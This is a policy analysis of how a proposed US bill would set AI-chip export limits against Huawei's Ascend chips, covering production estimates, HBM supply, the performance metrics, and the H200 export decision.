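Cambricon is the best known of Huawei's domestic rivals. McGuire puts its best chip, the Siyuan 590, at 80 percent of the performance of Nvidia's A100, which would give it a TPP of about 4,000. Cambricon plans to triple its output in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited in 3DTested's *Chinese tech firm Cambricon looks to step into Nvidia void*, though it was unclear which factory would make the chips.

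Alibaba, Baidu and Hygon also design accelerators, but none of them seems likely to supply the benchmark chip soon. They publish much less about their chips than Huawei does. In September 2025 Chinese state television showed a specification table that listed Alibaba's chip with 96 gigabytes of memory. Baidu sells the Kunlun P800 and has announced two successors, the M100 for 2026 and the M300 for 2027. Hygon, which began by licensing processor designs from AMD, sells its accelerators under the name DCU. The three firms matter to the production test mainly because their sales reduce the share of demand that a single Huawei model can meet.

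### The gap with Nvidia

According to Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's B300 performs 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations per second, nearly seven times as many as the Ascend 950. Its memory bandwidth is only twice that of the 950DT, at 8,000 gigabytes per second compared with 4,000.

Epoch AI forecasts a 17.5-fold gap in processing power in 2027, close to McGuire's figure of seventeen. Both used Huawei's earlier schedule, in which the 960 arrives at the end of 2027. Epoch AI's figures imply that Nvidia's next chip, Rubin, does about nine times as much 4-bit arithmetic as the 960 in its original specification. It would do about four and a half times as much as the faster 960PR. Nvidia's Rubin Ultra may be up to twice as fast as Rubin, but its densest systems have been delayed to 2028, according to recent reports. If Huawei keeps to its new dates, an estimate of seventeenfold looks too high for late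 2027, at least for 4-bit arithmetic.

Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, a longer-term forecast that depends less on any one launch. Huawei's 970, due in late 2028, would be its first chip to come close to Nvidia's B200 of late 2024.

Huawei's chips also perform worse in use than their specifications suggest. McGuire cites a finding by researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, that the 910C delivers 60 percent of the performance of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip with the same arithmetic speed as the H200. Based on the specifications, it should deliver nearly 80 percent. The gap is partly due to the software for Chinese chips, which Epoch AI describes as bug-prone and poorly documented. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips but could not complete the run, even with help from Huawei's engineers. Basing a limit on published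 specifications would therefore overstate the performance Huawei's customers get.

### Why Huawei cannot simply make more

US controls bar Chinese firms from having advanced AI chips made at foreign factories such as TSMC's, so Huawei relies on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. The United States and its allies also restrict sales of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. As a result, SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as TSMC.

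With less dense silicon, a designer can add performance by making each die (a single piece of silicon) larger. But defects fall more or less at random across a wafer, the disc from which a factory cuts its dies, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. In the simplest model, the yield, or share of dies that work, is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI works through an example in which 70 percent of Huawei's phone chips, at 137 square millimetres, come out good. With the same defect density, only 12 percent of dies of 800 square millimetres would.

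The same formula helps explain why the 950 is weaker than the 910C. Each chip contains two main dies, which measure about 665 square millimetres each in the 910C and about 400 in the 950. At the example's defect density, about 18 percent of the larger dies and 35 percent of the smaller ones would work. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so each wafer would produce roughly 3.3 times as many 950s as 910Cs. Each 950 has two-thirds of the processing power of a 910C, so the wafer's total processing power would about double. These yields are only illustrative, but they show how Huawei can get more total computing power by making a weaker chip. A limit based on the performance of individual chips would then fall as China's output rose.

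SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that SMIC's capacity would soon stop being the main constraint. It conservatively estimated that SMIC could make 45,000 wafers a month on advanced processes by the end of that year and 80,000 in 2027, while Ascend production would need at most 20,000 in its baseline scenario.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is scarcer. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before US controls took effect around the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up what remains in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expanding its HBM production from a very low base. Epoch AI estimates that CXMT and a smaller firm, XMC, can supply enough HBM in 2026 for about 240,000 950DTs, but only if each chip carries 96 gigabytes instead of 144.

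The shortage probably also explains the 950PR's memory. Xu described it as a low-cost HBM of Huawei's own design. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to the ordinary memory used in phones and laptops, partly because a purported photograph shows it too far from the main dies to be HBM. If that is right, Huawei can make the 950PR in quantity because the chip lacks the HBM that makes the 910C and the 950DT fast at inference.

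### How many chips Huawei makes

Estimates of Huawei's 2025 production range from Commerce's 200,000 chips to Epoch AI's 800,000. McGuire reports that people familiar with Huawei's plans said 300,000 to 400,000, and that SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could obtain 1.5 million dies but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, for lack of HBM. Phillips-Robins and Tan attribute a much higher figure to SemiAnalysis. McGuire used 400,000 as a central case and 800,000 as a deliberately extreme one, but 800,000 is now Epoch AI's central estimate.

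Huawei said it had deployed more than 1,000 systems built from the 910C by September 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). A full system holds 384 chips, so the total would be at least 384,000 910Cs, not counting any sold separately. This count is rough because some of the systems may be smaller, and Huawei built many of them in 2026, but Commerce's figure of 200,000 still looks too low.

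For 2026, McGuire's central case was one million Ascend chips, half of them 910Cs and half 950s, with two million as the high case. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million. It matches each model to the memory it can use:

| Model | Chips in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | non-HBM, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | stockpiled Samsung HBM and smuggled HBM |
| 950DT | 320,000 | Chinese HBM (240,000 chips), smuggled HBM (80,000) |

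The first figure is Huawei's reported shipping plan, and the others come from Epoch AI's model of memory supply. The smuggling estimate is speculative because it rests on unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

Estimates based on die supply are lower. Bloomberg reported a Huawei plan for 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million dies in total, according to RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips*, and IEEE ComSoc adds that the plan counted dies already in stock. At two dies per chip, that is at most 800,000 chips. JP Morgan expected Chinese factories to supply Huawei with 800,000 to 850,000 large dies in 2026, 3DTested reports. By area, 850,000 of those dies would be enough for about 740,000 chips of the 950's size, well below the 1.07 million 950s in Epoch AI's estimate.

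Analysts agree more closely on how Huawei's output compares with America's. Epoch AI equates Huawei's 1.5 million chips to 880,000 H100s in processing power, a little under 4 percent of what it expects Nvidia to ship in 2026. In *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will make only 1 to 2 percent as much as the United States.

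### Running the production test

A benchmark chip must meet 25 percent of demand, but the bill doesn't specify whether that share is measured in number of chips or in computing power. The table applies both measures to Epoch AI's 2026 production figures, using progressively wider definitions of demand.

| What counts as demand | 910C, by chips | 950PR, by chips | 910C, by TPP | 950PR, by TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
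| Huawei's output (1.5 million chips) | 29% | 50% | 39% | 43% |
| Plus 300,000 Cambricon chips | 24% | 42% | 36% | 40% |
| Plus 600,000 H200s | 18% | 31% | 22% | 24% |
| Domestic chips are half of demand (3.6 million) | 12% | 21% | 18% | 20% |

The 950DT would reach 21 percent at most, so it fails in every case.

If demand equals Huawei's output, the 910C qualifies and sets the limit on processing power. If demand also includes the 300,000 chips that Cambricon hoped to sell in 2026, all treated as Siyuan 590s, the 910C falls just below the threshold when measured by number of chips, and the weaker 950PR becomes the benchmark. The 910C would still qualify if Commerce counted total processing performance (TPP) instead, because Cambricon's chips add little computing power.

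The next row adds the 600,000 H200s that were reportedly in Hong Kong, on the assumption that Chinese companies wanted them. The 950PR remains the benchmark if the test counts chips, but if it counts TPP, no chip passes and Commerce must deny every application. The bill doesn't specify which to count, and that choice would determine whether American firms could sell anything.

The last row uses a TrendForce projection, cited in ChoZan's *China AI Chips*, that domestic chips could reach half of China's high-end market by the end of 2026. If Huawei's and Cambricon's 1.8 million chips are half of demand, no model passes by either method. The projection probably assumed more imports than Beijing has allowed, but Chinese companies would presumably have bought more chips than they could get.

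Unmet demand is the hardest part to estimate. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei cannot fill its domestic orders. Tom's Hardware reports that the price of the 950PR rose by about 20 percent as Chinese cloud companies rushed to buy it. McGuire modelled sales of three million H200s to China in 2026. If Chinese companies would buy that many, total demand would be at least 4.8 million chips and the 950PR's share would be 16 percent. But demand depends on price, and the bill doesn't specify one. The bill also covers Chinese companies' purchases for data centres abroad and purchases by buyers in Russia, Iran and elsewhere, all of which lower a Chinese model's share.

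A worse shortage therefore makes the test harder to pass, even if Huawei's output does not change. The result also depends on the production estimate. If one model had made up all of Huawei's output in 2025, it would have passed with demand of up to 800,000 chips using Commerce's estimate, or up to 3.2 million using Epoch AI's.

### Several makers and frequent new models

At most four models can each meet a quarter of demand. As more companies enter the market, it becomes more likely that no model will, even if Chinese firms together supply most of the chips China uses. JP Morgan forecasts that Cambricon will go from 25,000 or 30,000 large chips in 2025 to more than 300,000 in 2026, much faster growth than the tripling that Bloomberg reported. Epoch AI expects competition for memory to cut Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM from 75 percent in 2026 to 65 percent in 2028.

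Huawei also divides its output among models. Xu promised a new generation every year, and the revised roadmap is faster, with the 960DT due one quarter after the 950DT. In 2027 Huawei may be making two versions of the 950 and two of the 960. McGuire's central forecast for that year is two million chips. An even split would be 500,000 of each model, or 25 percent of Huawei's output, so all four would fall below the threshold if demand exceeded that output.

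A new chip would be more likely to set the benchmark if Commerce annualised its current rate of production. If Huawei launched a model in July and made 60,000 a month, Commerce would then count 720,000 chips, compared with 360,000 if it used the calendar-year total. The bill requires "sustained serial production" but sets no minimum period.

Commerce would also have to decide whether the 950PR and the 950DT are one item or two. They use the same silicon, and by Epoch AI's figures Huawei will make 1.07 million of them in 2026. Together they would pass in every row of the table, even the last, where they account for 30 percent of demand by number of chips and 28 percent by TPP. But their memory bandwidths differ greatly, so if Commerce treated them as one item and used the better version's specifications, the 950PR's sales would help set a benchmark of 4,000 gigabytes per second, a bandwidth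 most of the chips do not have.

Most of these problems come from defining scale as a share of demand. In his August 2025 letter, Moolenaar asked only that the benchmark be the best chip China can produce at scale, according to the House Select Committee on China's summary. A fixed minimum, such as 200,000 chips a year, would be arbitrary, but Commerce would not need to estimate demand, and a new competitor could not disqualify Huawei's best chip. All three current models would meet that minimum in 2026, according to Epoch AI's figures.

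### Chips with parts made abroad

The 910C might not qualify as a domestic benchmark even if Huawei made enough of them. Huawei obtained TSMC dies for both the 910B and the 910C through a Chinese company called Sophgo, and McGuire writes that no outsider knows how many of these chips Chinese factories have made from start to finish. According to Epoch AI, a teardown of the 910C found TSMC dies and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix.

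The bill excludes chips fabricated abroad, which makes sense for a limit meant to reflect what China can produce, since Huawei cannot replace its foreign-made dies once they run out. But Huawei assembles the finished chip in China, and an exporter who wanted a higher limit could argue that assembly is part of fabrication. Commerce would have good reason to reject that argument, because the dies that do the computing were made in Taiwan.

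If Commerce counts only 910Cs with Chinese-made dies, a small share of chips with foreign dies could disqualify the model. Even when demand is no larger than Huawei's output, the 910C needs 375,000 qualifying chips to reach 25 percent by number. Epoch AI expects 430,000 910Cs in total, so the model would fail if more than 13 percent of them used TSMC dies. If Commerce measured by TPP instead, it would fail above about 35 percent. SemiAnalysis expected in 2025 that the stock of TSMC dies would last no more than nine months, so a 910C from 2026 could contain either TSMC or Chinese-made dies.

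The U.S. House bill requires that qualifying hardware be "physically fabricated" in China but does not specify whether this applies to every component. If it applies to memory, their foreign memory would disqualify all 430,000 of the 910Cs in Epoch AI's estimate and the 80,000 950DTs that use smuggled HBM. The only candidate left would be the 950PR, which has the lowest memory bandwidth of the three.

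Answering these questions would take detailed information about individual factories. A separate proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would have Commerce report every year on Chinese chips' specifications and production numbers, the factories that make them, those factories' yields, and China's HBM output. These reports would help establish how many qualifying chips China makes, though Commerce would still have to estimate demand.

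Feith warned in June 2026 that a gap in US rules might again let Chinese companies order advanced chips from TSMC and Samsung. Under the SCALE Act, those chips could not serve as the benchmark, but Chinese companies' purchases of them would still count as demand. If the gap exists and Chinese companies use it, they would get better chips, and any Chinese-made model could meet only a smaller share of demand, perhaps too small for any to qualify as the benchmark.

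## Turning the benchmark into a numerical limit

To apply the SCALE Act's 110 percent ceiling, Commerce would have to publish at least three numbers, because the bill requires metrics for processing power, interconnect bandwidth and memory. In processing power, Nvidia's H20 is far below any limit based on Huawei's current chips, and the H200 is above all such limits. The comparison is less clear for memory bandwidth, so whether the H20 could be sold depends on which Chinese chip sets the limit and how Commerce combines the three metrics. The bill doesn't specify how to combine them.

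### Checking the specifications

Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. That gives a TPP of 12,480 (780 × 16), and 110 percent of that is 13,728. Huawei's advertised total for a 384-chip system implies almost the same speed per chip, and *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) confirms that the total counts 16-bit operations.

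The chip's 8-bit rating gives a slightly lower TPP. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a paper on Huawei's own tests, reports each chip's output both in total and per unit of rated speed. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a rated speed of about 1,504 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or a TPP of about 12,030. The US formula uses the higher TPP, so the limit stays at about 13,700.

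Unlike other accounts, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology writes that Huawei cut the 910C's specifications back to those of the 910B, which the center puts at 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That would make the limit 7,040. The claim is hard to reconcile with Huawei's paper, which describes two full dies working together, but Commerce would have to settle the disagreement before publishing a figure.

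For the 950 series, the roadmap TPP of 8,000 gives a limit of 8,800, but the finished chips vary. Lockwood's *Ascend 910* cites Huawei's technical white paper, which lists versions with 36, 32 or 28 working cores. Chipmakers often switch off a chip's faulty cores and sell it as a slower model.

| Version | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | 110 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT, 36 cores | 547 | 8,752 | 9,627 |
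| 950PR, 32 cores | 486 | 7,776 | 8,554 |
| 950PR, 28 cores | 425 | 6,800 | 7,480 |

The Atlas 350, an accelerator card that went on sale in March 2026, uses the 28-core 950PR. Huawei also lists a server with eight 950DTs at 3,400 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 425 trillion per chip, so it apparently uses 28-core chips too. The fastest version is 29 percent faster than the slowest, a difference nearly three times as large as the bill's margin. Commerce would therefore need to know how many 950s of each version Huawei makes.

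The American H20 and H200 are well documented. Nvidia rates the links of both at 900 gigabytes per second, counting data sent and received. Specifications are less certain for the B30A, a cut-down chip from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation that was proposed for China but that President Trump declined to approve. McGuire gives the H200 20 percent more memory bandwidth than the B30A, which puts the B30A at 4,000 gigabytes per second, half that of Nvidia's B300. If the rest of the chip is also half a B300, its TPP is about 27,000 and its links run at 900 gigabytes per second. *AI Chart Weekly* (2025), from the Japanese bank MUFG, calls the H200 "nearly on par" with the B30A, which suggests a lower TPP. Counting only 16-bit operations, half a Blackwell chip would have a TPP of roughly 20,000, far above any limit in question.

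### The limits at 110 percent

The table uses roadmap figures for the 950 series. The 910C's memory and interconnect bandwidths come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*.

| | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Interconnect (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit based on the 910C | 13,728 | 3,520 | 862 |
| Limit based on the 950PR | 8,800 | 1,760 | 2,200 |
| Limit based on the 950DT | 8,800 | 4,400 | 2,200 |
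| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | about 2,000 | 600 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 900 |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | 900 |
| Nvidia B30A (estimate) | 27,000 | 4,000 | 900 |

The H20 has 17 percent of the processing power that a limit based on the 910C would allow. The H200 exceeds that limit by 15 percent and has 1.8 times the processing power that a limit based on either 950 chip would allow.

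The H20's memory bandwidth, by contrast, exceeds the 910C limit by 14 percent and the 950PR limit by more than 100 percent, and passes only if the 950DT is the benchmark. The H20 also exceeds the 910C's interconnect limit by 38 gigabytes per second.

The 950PR would be an especially restrictive benchmark because its memory bandwidth is so low that even the A100, released in 2020, would exceed the limit. It could realistically become the benchmark, since on Epoch AI's production figures it passes more versions of the production test than any other Huawei chip.

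### Smaller margins

Commerce could also set the limit level with the benchmark chip or below it.

| Benchmark and margin | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Interconnect (GB/s) | H20 exceeds | H200 exceeds | B30A exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C, zero | 12,480 | 3,200 | 784 | memory, interconnect | all three | all three |
| 910C, minus 10% | 11,232 | 2,880 | 706 | memory, interconnect | all three | all three |
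| 950PR, zero | 8,000 | 1,600 | 2,000 | memory | TPP, memory | TPP, memory |
| 950PR, minus 10% | 7,200 | 1,440 | 1,800 | memory | TPP, memory | TPP, memory |
| 950DT, zero | 8,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | none | TPP, memory | TPP |
| 950DT, minus 10% | 7,200 | 3,600 | 1,800 | memory | TPP, memory | TPP, memory |

For these three chips, moving the margin from plus 10 to minus 10 percent changes only one outcome. The H20 passes a limit set at the 950DT's level, because the two chips have the same memory bandwidth, but fails one set 10 percent lower. The choice of benchmark chip affects the outcomes much more than the margin does.

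The H200 would fall within the limit only if the margin above the 910C were far larger, at least 27 percent for processing power and 50 percent for memory bandwidth. The H20 would need a 25 percent margin, entirely because of its memory bandwidth.

### Passing every metric or only one

All of this assumes that a chip must stay within every limit, but the bill does not require that. The U.S. House text caps exports at 110 percent of the benchmark's performance "as measured by the metrics" and has no rule for a chip that is under one limit and over another.

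The January 2026 rule is a natural model because it allows lenient review only for chips below both of its ceilings. If the SCALE Act used the same approach, it would block the H20 whenever the 910C or the 950PR is the benchmark, even though the H20 can do less than a fifth as much arithmetic as the 910C.

Commerce could instead refuse only chips that exceed all the limits. With a 950 as the benchmark, that would restrict almost nothing. Nvidia's B300 has a TPP of about 54,000, six times the ceiling, but it would still pass because its links carry 1,800 gigabytes per second, within the 2,200 allowed. A Commerce Secretary would be very unlikely to adopt this reading.

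An average is more plausible. Relative to the 910C, the H20 scores 19 percent on processing power, 125 percent on memory bandwidth and 115 percent on interconnect, for an average of 86 percent. The H200 averages about 130 percent, so a limit of 110 percent would allow the H20 and block the H200. But the average matters little to a buyer who wants to run models. The H20 can generate text for a single user faster than the 910C, and a designer could increase that advantage by trading more processing power for memory bandwidth.

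Comparing the H20 with Huawei's Atlas 350 shows how much depends on the weights. Huawei claims the Atlas 350 has 2.87 times the H20's performance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026). That matches the ratio of their 16-bit speeds, 425 to 148. But the H20 has 2.86 times the Atlas 350's memory bandwidth. The Atlas 350 should therefore be much faster at processing a long prompt, and the H20 much faster at writing the answer.

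The metric "memory capacity bandwidth" is garbled. If Commerce read it as capacity, as the House committee's summary does, a limit based on the 910C would be 140.8 gigabytes. The original H20 has 96 gigabytes, well under the limit. The H200 has 141 gigabytes, according to Moolenaar's (2026) letter about the January rule, and would exceed the limit by 0.2. Moolenaar first proposed a pegged limit largely because of the H20's memory, but under this reading the H20 would be blocked only because it slightly exceeds the interconnect limit.

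### One benchmark chip or a different one for each metric

The bill bases the limit on "the most capable AI hardware item" that passes the production test. That wording suggests a single chip, but no Huawei chip leads on every measure. The 910C has the most processing power, the 950DT has the most memory bandwidth, and both 950s have faster links than the 910C.

Suppose the 910C and the 950DT both passed the production test and Commerce ranked them by processing power. The 910C would then set all three limits, including 3,520 gigabytes per second for memory bandwidth. Commerce would have to refuse an American chip with 4,000 gigabytes per second, even though Huawei was already making a chip with that much bandwidth in quantity.

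Taking the best Chinese figure for each metric would avoid this. The limits would be a TPP of 13,728, memory bandwidth of 4,400 and interconnect bandwidth of 2,200, and the H20 would pass. But an American firm could then sell a chip far more than 10 percent better than any chip China makes. A chip at all three limits would have 38 percent more memory bandwidth than the 910C and 2.8 times its interconnect bandwidth. It would also have 1.7 times the 950DT's processing power.

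This approach still has some merit. A Chinese data centre can buy different chips for different jobs, and Xu presented the 950PR and the 950DT as such a pair. China's best chip for each job arguably determines what it can do at that job. However, a buyer with one chip that does everything well can switch it between jobs as demand changes, and the bill's text fits a single benchmark better.

### Designing up to the limit

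The researcher Lennart Heim said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* that with the H20, Nvidia "maxed out the specifications that are not controlled", chiefly memory bandwidth. A pegged limit with three metrics would close that gap but leave others open.

To meet every limit based on the 910C, Nvidia would have to reduce the H200's arithmetic speed by 13 percent, its memory bandwidth by 27 percent and its link speed by 4 percent. These cuts are modest compared with those it made for the H20. But because the bill caps exports relative to US shipments, Nvidia would also have to find American buyers for the modified chip. It could then compete on features the metrics leave out, such as memory capacity, energy use and software.

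Number formats are another such feature. McGuire notes that the H200 directly supports 8-bit floating-point numbers, which make inference more efficient, and that Huawei's best chips in 2025 did not. TPP does not count this advantage, but it may be small in practice. Huawei's paper describes running DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese language model, with 8-bit whole numbers instead, and on 16 accuracy tests this version was never as much as one point below DeepSeek's official service.

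Performance density, which Commerce could add to the bill's metrics, would restrict American designers much more. The 910C has about 1,330 square millimetres of main silicon, which gives a density of 9.4 and a limit of 10.3. The H200, made on TSMC's denser process, has a density of 19.4. Under that limit, a chip with 814 square millimetres of silicon, the size of Nvidia's Hopper, could have a TPP of at most 8,400, which is 39 percent less than the 910C-based limit on TPP allows. Designers could get around the density limit only by using an older manufacturing process or wasting a great deal of silicon.

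### Rated and measured performance

These limits all come from data sheets, and estimates of the 910C's actual performance vary widely. DeepSeek's estimate that it achieves 60 percent of an Nvidia H100's performance is weaker evidence than its frequent use suggests. According to XPU.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910*, DeepSeek has deleted the reports and the details are unavailable, so nobody can check which task produced the number. McGuire compares the 910C with the H100 in the main text and with the H200 in an appendix.

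In Huawei's own tests, the 910C was about 90 percent as fast as an H100. Its engineers ran DeepSeek-R1 on 256 chips, using 96 to process prompts and 160 to generate answers. The first group processed 5,655 prompt tokens per second per chip, compared with 6,288 for an H100, and the second generated 1,943 output tokens per second per chip, compared with 2,172.

Huawei had an interest in a good result, and it took the Nvidia figures from other people's published tests instead of running the chips side by side. The H100 served larger batches of requests in the output test and took slightly longer per token. DeepSeek's best published results on the H800, a version of the H100 made for China with slower links between chips, are higher than the H100 figures that Huawei used. Huawei had also tuned its software closely to one model, so an ordinary customer with a new model would probably do worse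 than 90 percent. The two findings therefore do not necessarily conflict.

The bill's 10 percent margin is small compared with the uncertainty about the 910C's performance. An American chip with a TPP of exactly 13,728 that performs as well for its rating as an H100 would do 87 percent of an H100's work. That is 45 percent more than the Chinese chip does if DeepSeek is right about the 910C, but 4 percent less if Huawei is right.

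Commerce could measure the chips' performance instead. With DeepSeek's figure, the most capable chip allowed would have 66 percent of an H100's performance, equivalent to a TPP of about 10,400. With Huawei's figure, it would have 99 percent, equivalent to a TPP of about 15,700, and the H200 would exceed the limit on processing power by 1 percent.

Measured performance depends on the task, so the measurement needs a standard one. In Huawei's tests, the same chip generated 2,733 tokens per second with short prompts and a relaxed time limit for each token, but only 538 with longer prompts and a strict time limit. Results on the same hardware also improve as engineers refine the software.

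The bill requires an independent laboratory to test every American shipment but requires no tests of Chinese chips. Commerce would at least need to buy some Chinese chips and check Huawei's ratings. It could then keep using the ratings, which are easier to apply, and account for real performance by setting the limit below the 110 percent maximum. Based on DeepSeek's figure, an American chip that did the same work as a 910C would need a TPP of about 9,500, or 76 percent of the 910C's rating.

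Interconnect is the least comparable of the three metrics. The 950 silicon can exchange about 2,000 gigabytes per second, but Lockwood lists 424 for two linked Atlas 350 cards and 318 for four. If Commerce used 424 as the benchmark, the limit would be 466, too low to allow even the A100. In Huawei's largest systems, the 2,000 figure measures how much data each chip can exchange with a shared network. Epoch AI notes that data for a distant chip may pass through several congested links, whereas all 72 chips in an Nvidia rack can communicate at full speed at once. A limit of 2,200 gigabytes per second based on the 950 would therefore overstate what Huawei's customers get.

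### One chip or a whole system

Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 uses optical cables to link 384 910C chips across 16 racks, so that they work much like one computer. When the CloudMatrix launched, Nvidia's comparable product was the GB200 NVL72, a single rack with 72 Blackwell chips.

| | CloudMatrix 384 relative to the NVL72 |
|---|---|
| Number of chips | 5.3 times |
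| 16-bit arithmetic | about 1.7 times |
| Memory capacity | 3.6 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.1 times |
| Electricity | 4.1 times |

Patel and colleagues explain that each 910C has about a third of a Blackwell chip's performance, but the Huawei system more than makes up for this by using five times as many chips. However, it uses about 2.5 times as much electricity per unit of arithmetic.

Because the bill also covers whole computers, an exporter could propose a complete CloudMatrix as the benchmark. Its total TPP is about 4.8 million, which would make the limit 5.3 million. A rack of 72 B300s has a TPP of about 3.9 million and would also be within the corresponding limits on total memory and interconnect bandwidth. If Commerce accepted that benchmark, exporters could ship whole racks of B300s under a limit meant to hold exports to the level of Chinese chips.

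A system also has no natural size. Xu announced the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, the successor to the CloudMatrix, with up to 8,192 chips, while Huawei's product page lists a maximum of 1,024. A limit based on the first figure would be eight times higher than one based on the second. Xu also said that the full version would have 6.7 times the computing power of a planned Nvidia system but use 56.8 times as many chips, which would make each Huawei chip about an eighth as powerful as each Nvidia chip.

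Patel and colleagues describe China as having abundant power but few chips, and each CloudMatrix system uses 384 of the chips that Huawei struggles to make. For setting an export limit, it is therefore more useful to consider how much one more chip adds than to compare whole systems.

Chinese buyers can also connect American chips into large systems. A system of 384 H200s would have 27 percent more arithmetic performance than a CloudMatrix, the same advantage that one H200 has over one 910C. Chinese companies have connected even the much weaker H20s this way. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review* (2025), Tencent trained models on H20 clusters large enough to count as supercomputers under US law.

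### The comparison behind the H200 decision

A comparison of systems seems to have influenced the most important recent decision on chip exports. Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) reports that President Trump approved H200 sales after concluding that the security risk was lower because Huawei already offered systems with comparable performance. Officials had considered options ranging from selling China no AI chips to flooding its market to overwhelm Huawei.

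Moolenaar quoted more of the Bloomberg story in a letter to Lutnick on 12 December 2025, which the House Select Committee on China (2025) published. According to the story, officials had focused on the CloudMatrix 384 and found that it performed as well as an NVL72 with Nvidia's most advanced Blackwell chips. They also considered estimates that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, many times Epoch AI's later estimate of 430,000.

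Bloomberg attributed its account to one unnamed person familiar with the deliberations. The public defence was vaguer and did not mention Huawei's systems. Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports* quotes a White House spokesman, Kush Desai, as saying that the administration was committed to the dominance of American technology "without compromising on national security". Bloomberg's report is credible, and it fits the timing and the later rule, but no official seems to have made the comparison with Huawei on the record.

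The comparison is fair, since the CloudMatrix does beat the NVL72 on total arithmetic, but it is a weak reason to sell the H200. Moolenaar replied that Huawei gets this result only by using more than five times as many chips, and that a country's total computing power is what matters for advanced AI. Also, if Huawei's system really meant that Nvidia's best rack posed no threat, officials could have approved Blackwell chips on the same grounds, and they did not.

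A limit based on the 910C alone would have led to the opposite decision, because the H200 exceeds that chip on all three metrics. Moolenaar asked for a briefing on the evidence by 15 January 2026. The rule that made H200 licences possible took effect the same day.

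## How the limit moves over time, compared with other rules

The limits calculated so far are based on the chips Huawei was making in late 2026. Under the SCALE Act, Commerce would reset the limit at least once a year. How well that works depends on how old Commerce's information is and what happens when that information is wrong.

### From estimate to limit

If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the report on Chinese chips would be due by late September and the first limit by 1 January 2028. A report finished in September could cover production up to about the middle of the year. If the limit applied throughout 2028, the data behind it would be six months old at the start and eighteen months old by the end. The data could be even older in later years, because the bill doesn't clearly require a new report each time.

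Chinese chips may improve a lot in that time. Huawei's fastest chip had a TPP of 12,480 in early 2025, and the company plans to reach up to 32,000 in the third quarter of 2027. That is growth of about 46 percent a year, so the bill's 10 percent margin covers only about three months of progress. At that pace, a limit of 110 percent would equal about 91 percent of China's current best chip on the day it took effect, and 63 percent a year later. The real figures would change in jumps as new chips came out, and the production test would add more delay. Moolenaar wants American companies to sell chips slightly better than China's, but while Chinese chips are improving quickly, a yearly limit would usually hold American companies to worse ones.

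Under the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, a limit would apply as soon as Commerce set it. The bill requires 90 days' notice only for changes to the metrics. Licences already granted would apparently stay valid, since the limit governs licence applications. Exporters don't need much warning of a higher limit, but they would need warning if no Chinese chip passed the production test, because Commerce would then have to refuse every new application immediately.

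Moolenaar's August 2025 letter (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025) asked for a minimum level of confidence in the intelligence. The bill also drops this requirement, so Commerce would have to set a limit even if the agencies had little confidence in their findings.

### When a newer chip is slower

If Commerce always used the full margin and never invoked the national security exception to the bar on lowering the limit, the rule would be:

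new limit = the larger of last year's limit and 1.1 × the benchmark chip's performance

This matters because Huawei's 950 chips have a lower TPP than the 910C. Suppose the benchmark is the 910C in the first year, a 950 in the second and the 960DT in the third.

| Year | Benchmark chip | TPP | 110 percent | Limit if it cannot fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 910C | 12,480 | 13,728 | 13,728 |
| 2 | 950DT | 8,000 | 8,800 | 13,728 |
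| 3 | 960DT | 16,000 | 17,600 | 17,600 |

In the second year, the limit would be 172 percent of the TPP of the chip that China was making in quantity. For processing power, this would change little in practice, because none of the H20, A100, H200 and B30A has a TPP between 8,800 and 13,728.

The bar on lowering the limits could matter more for memory. The bill doesn't specify whether the bar applies to each metric separately. If it does, the second year's limits would combine the 910C's TPP with the 950DT's memory and interconnect bandwidth, and the H20 would fall within all three. If Commerce had to keep the first year's limits as a set, the H20 would still exceed the memory bandwidth limit.

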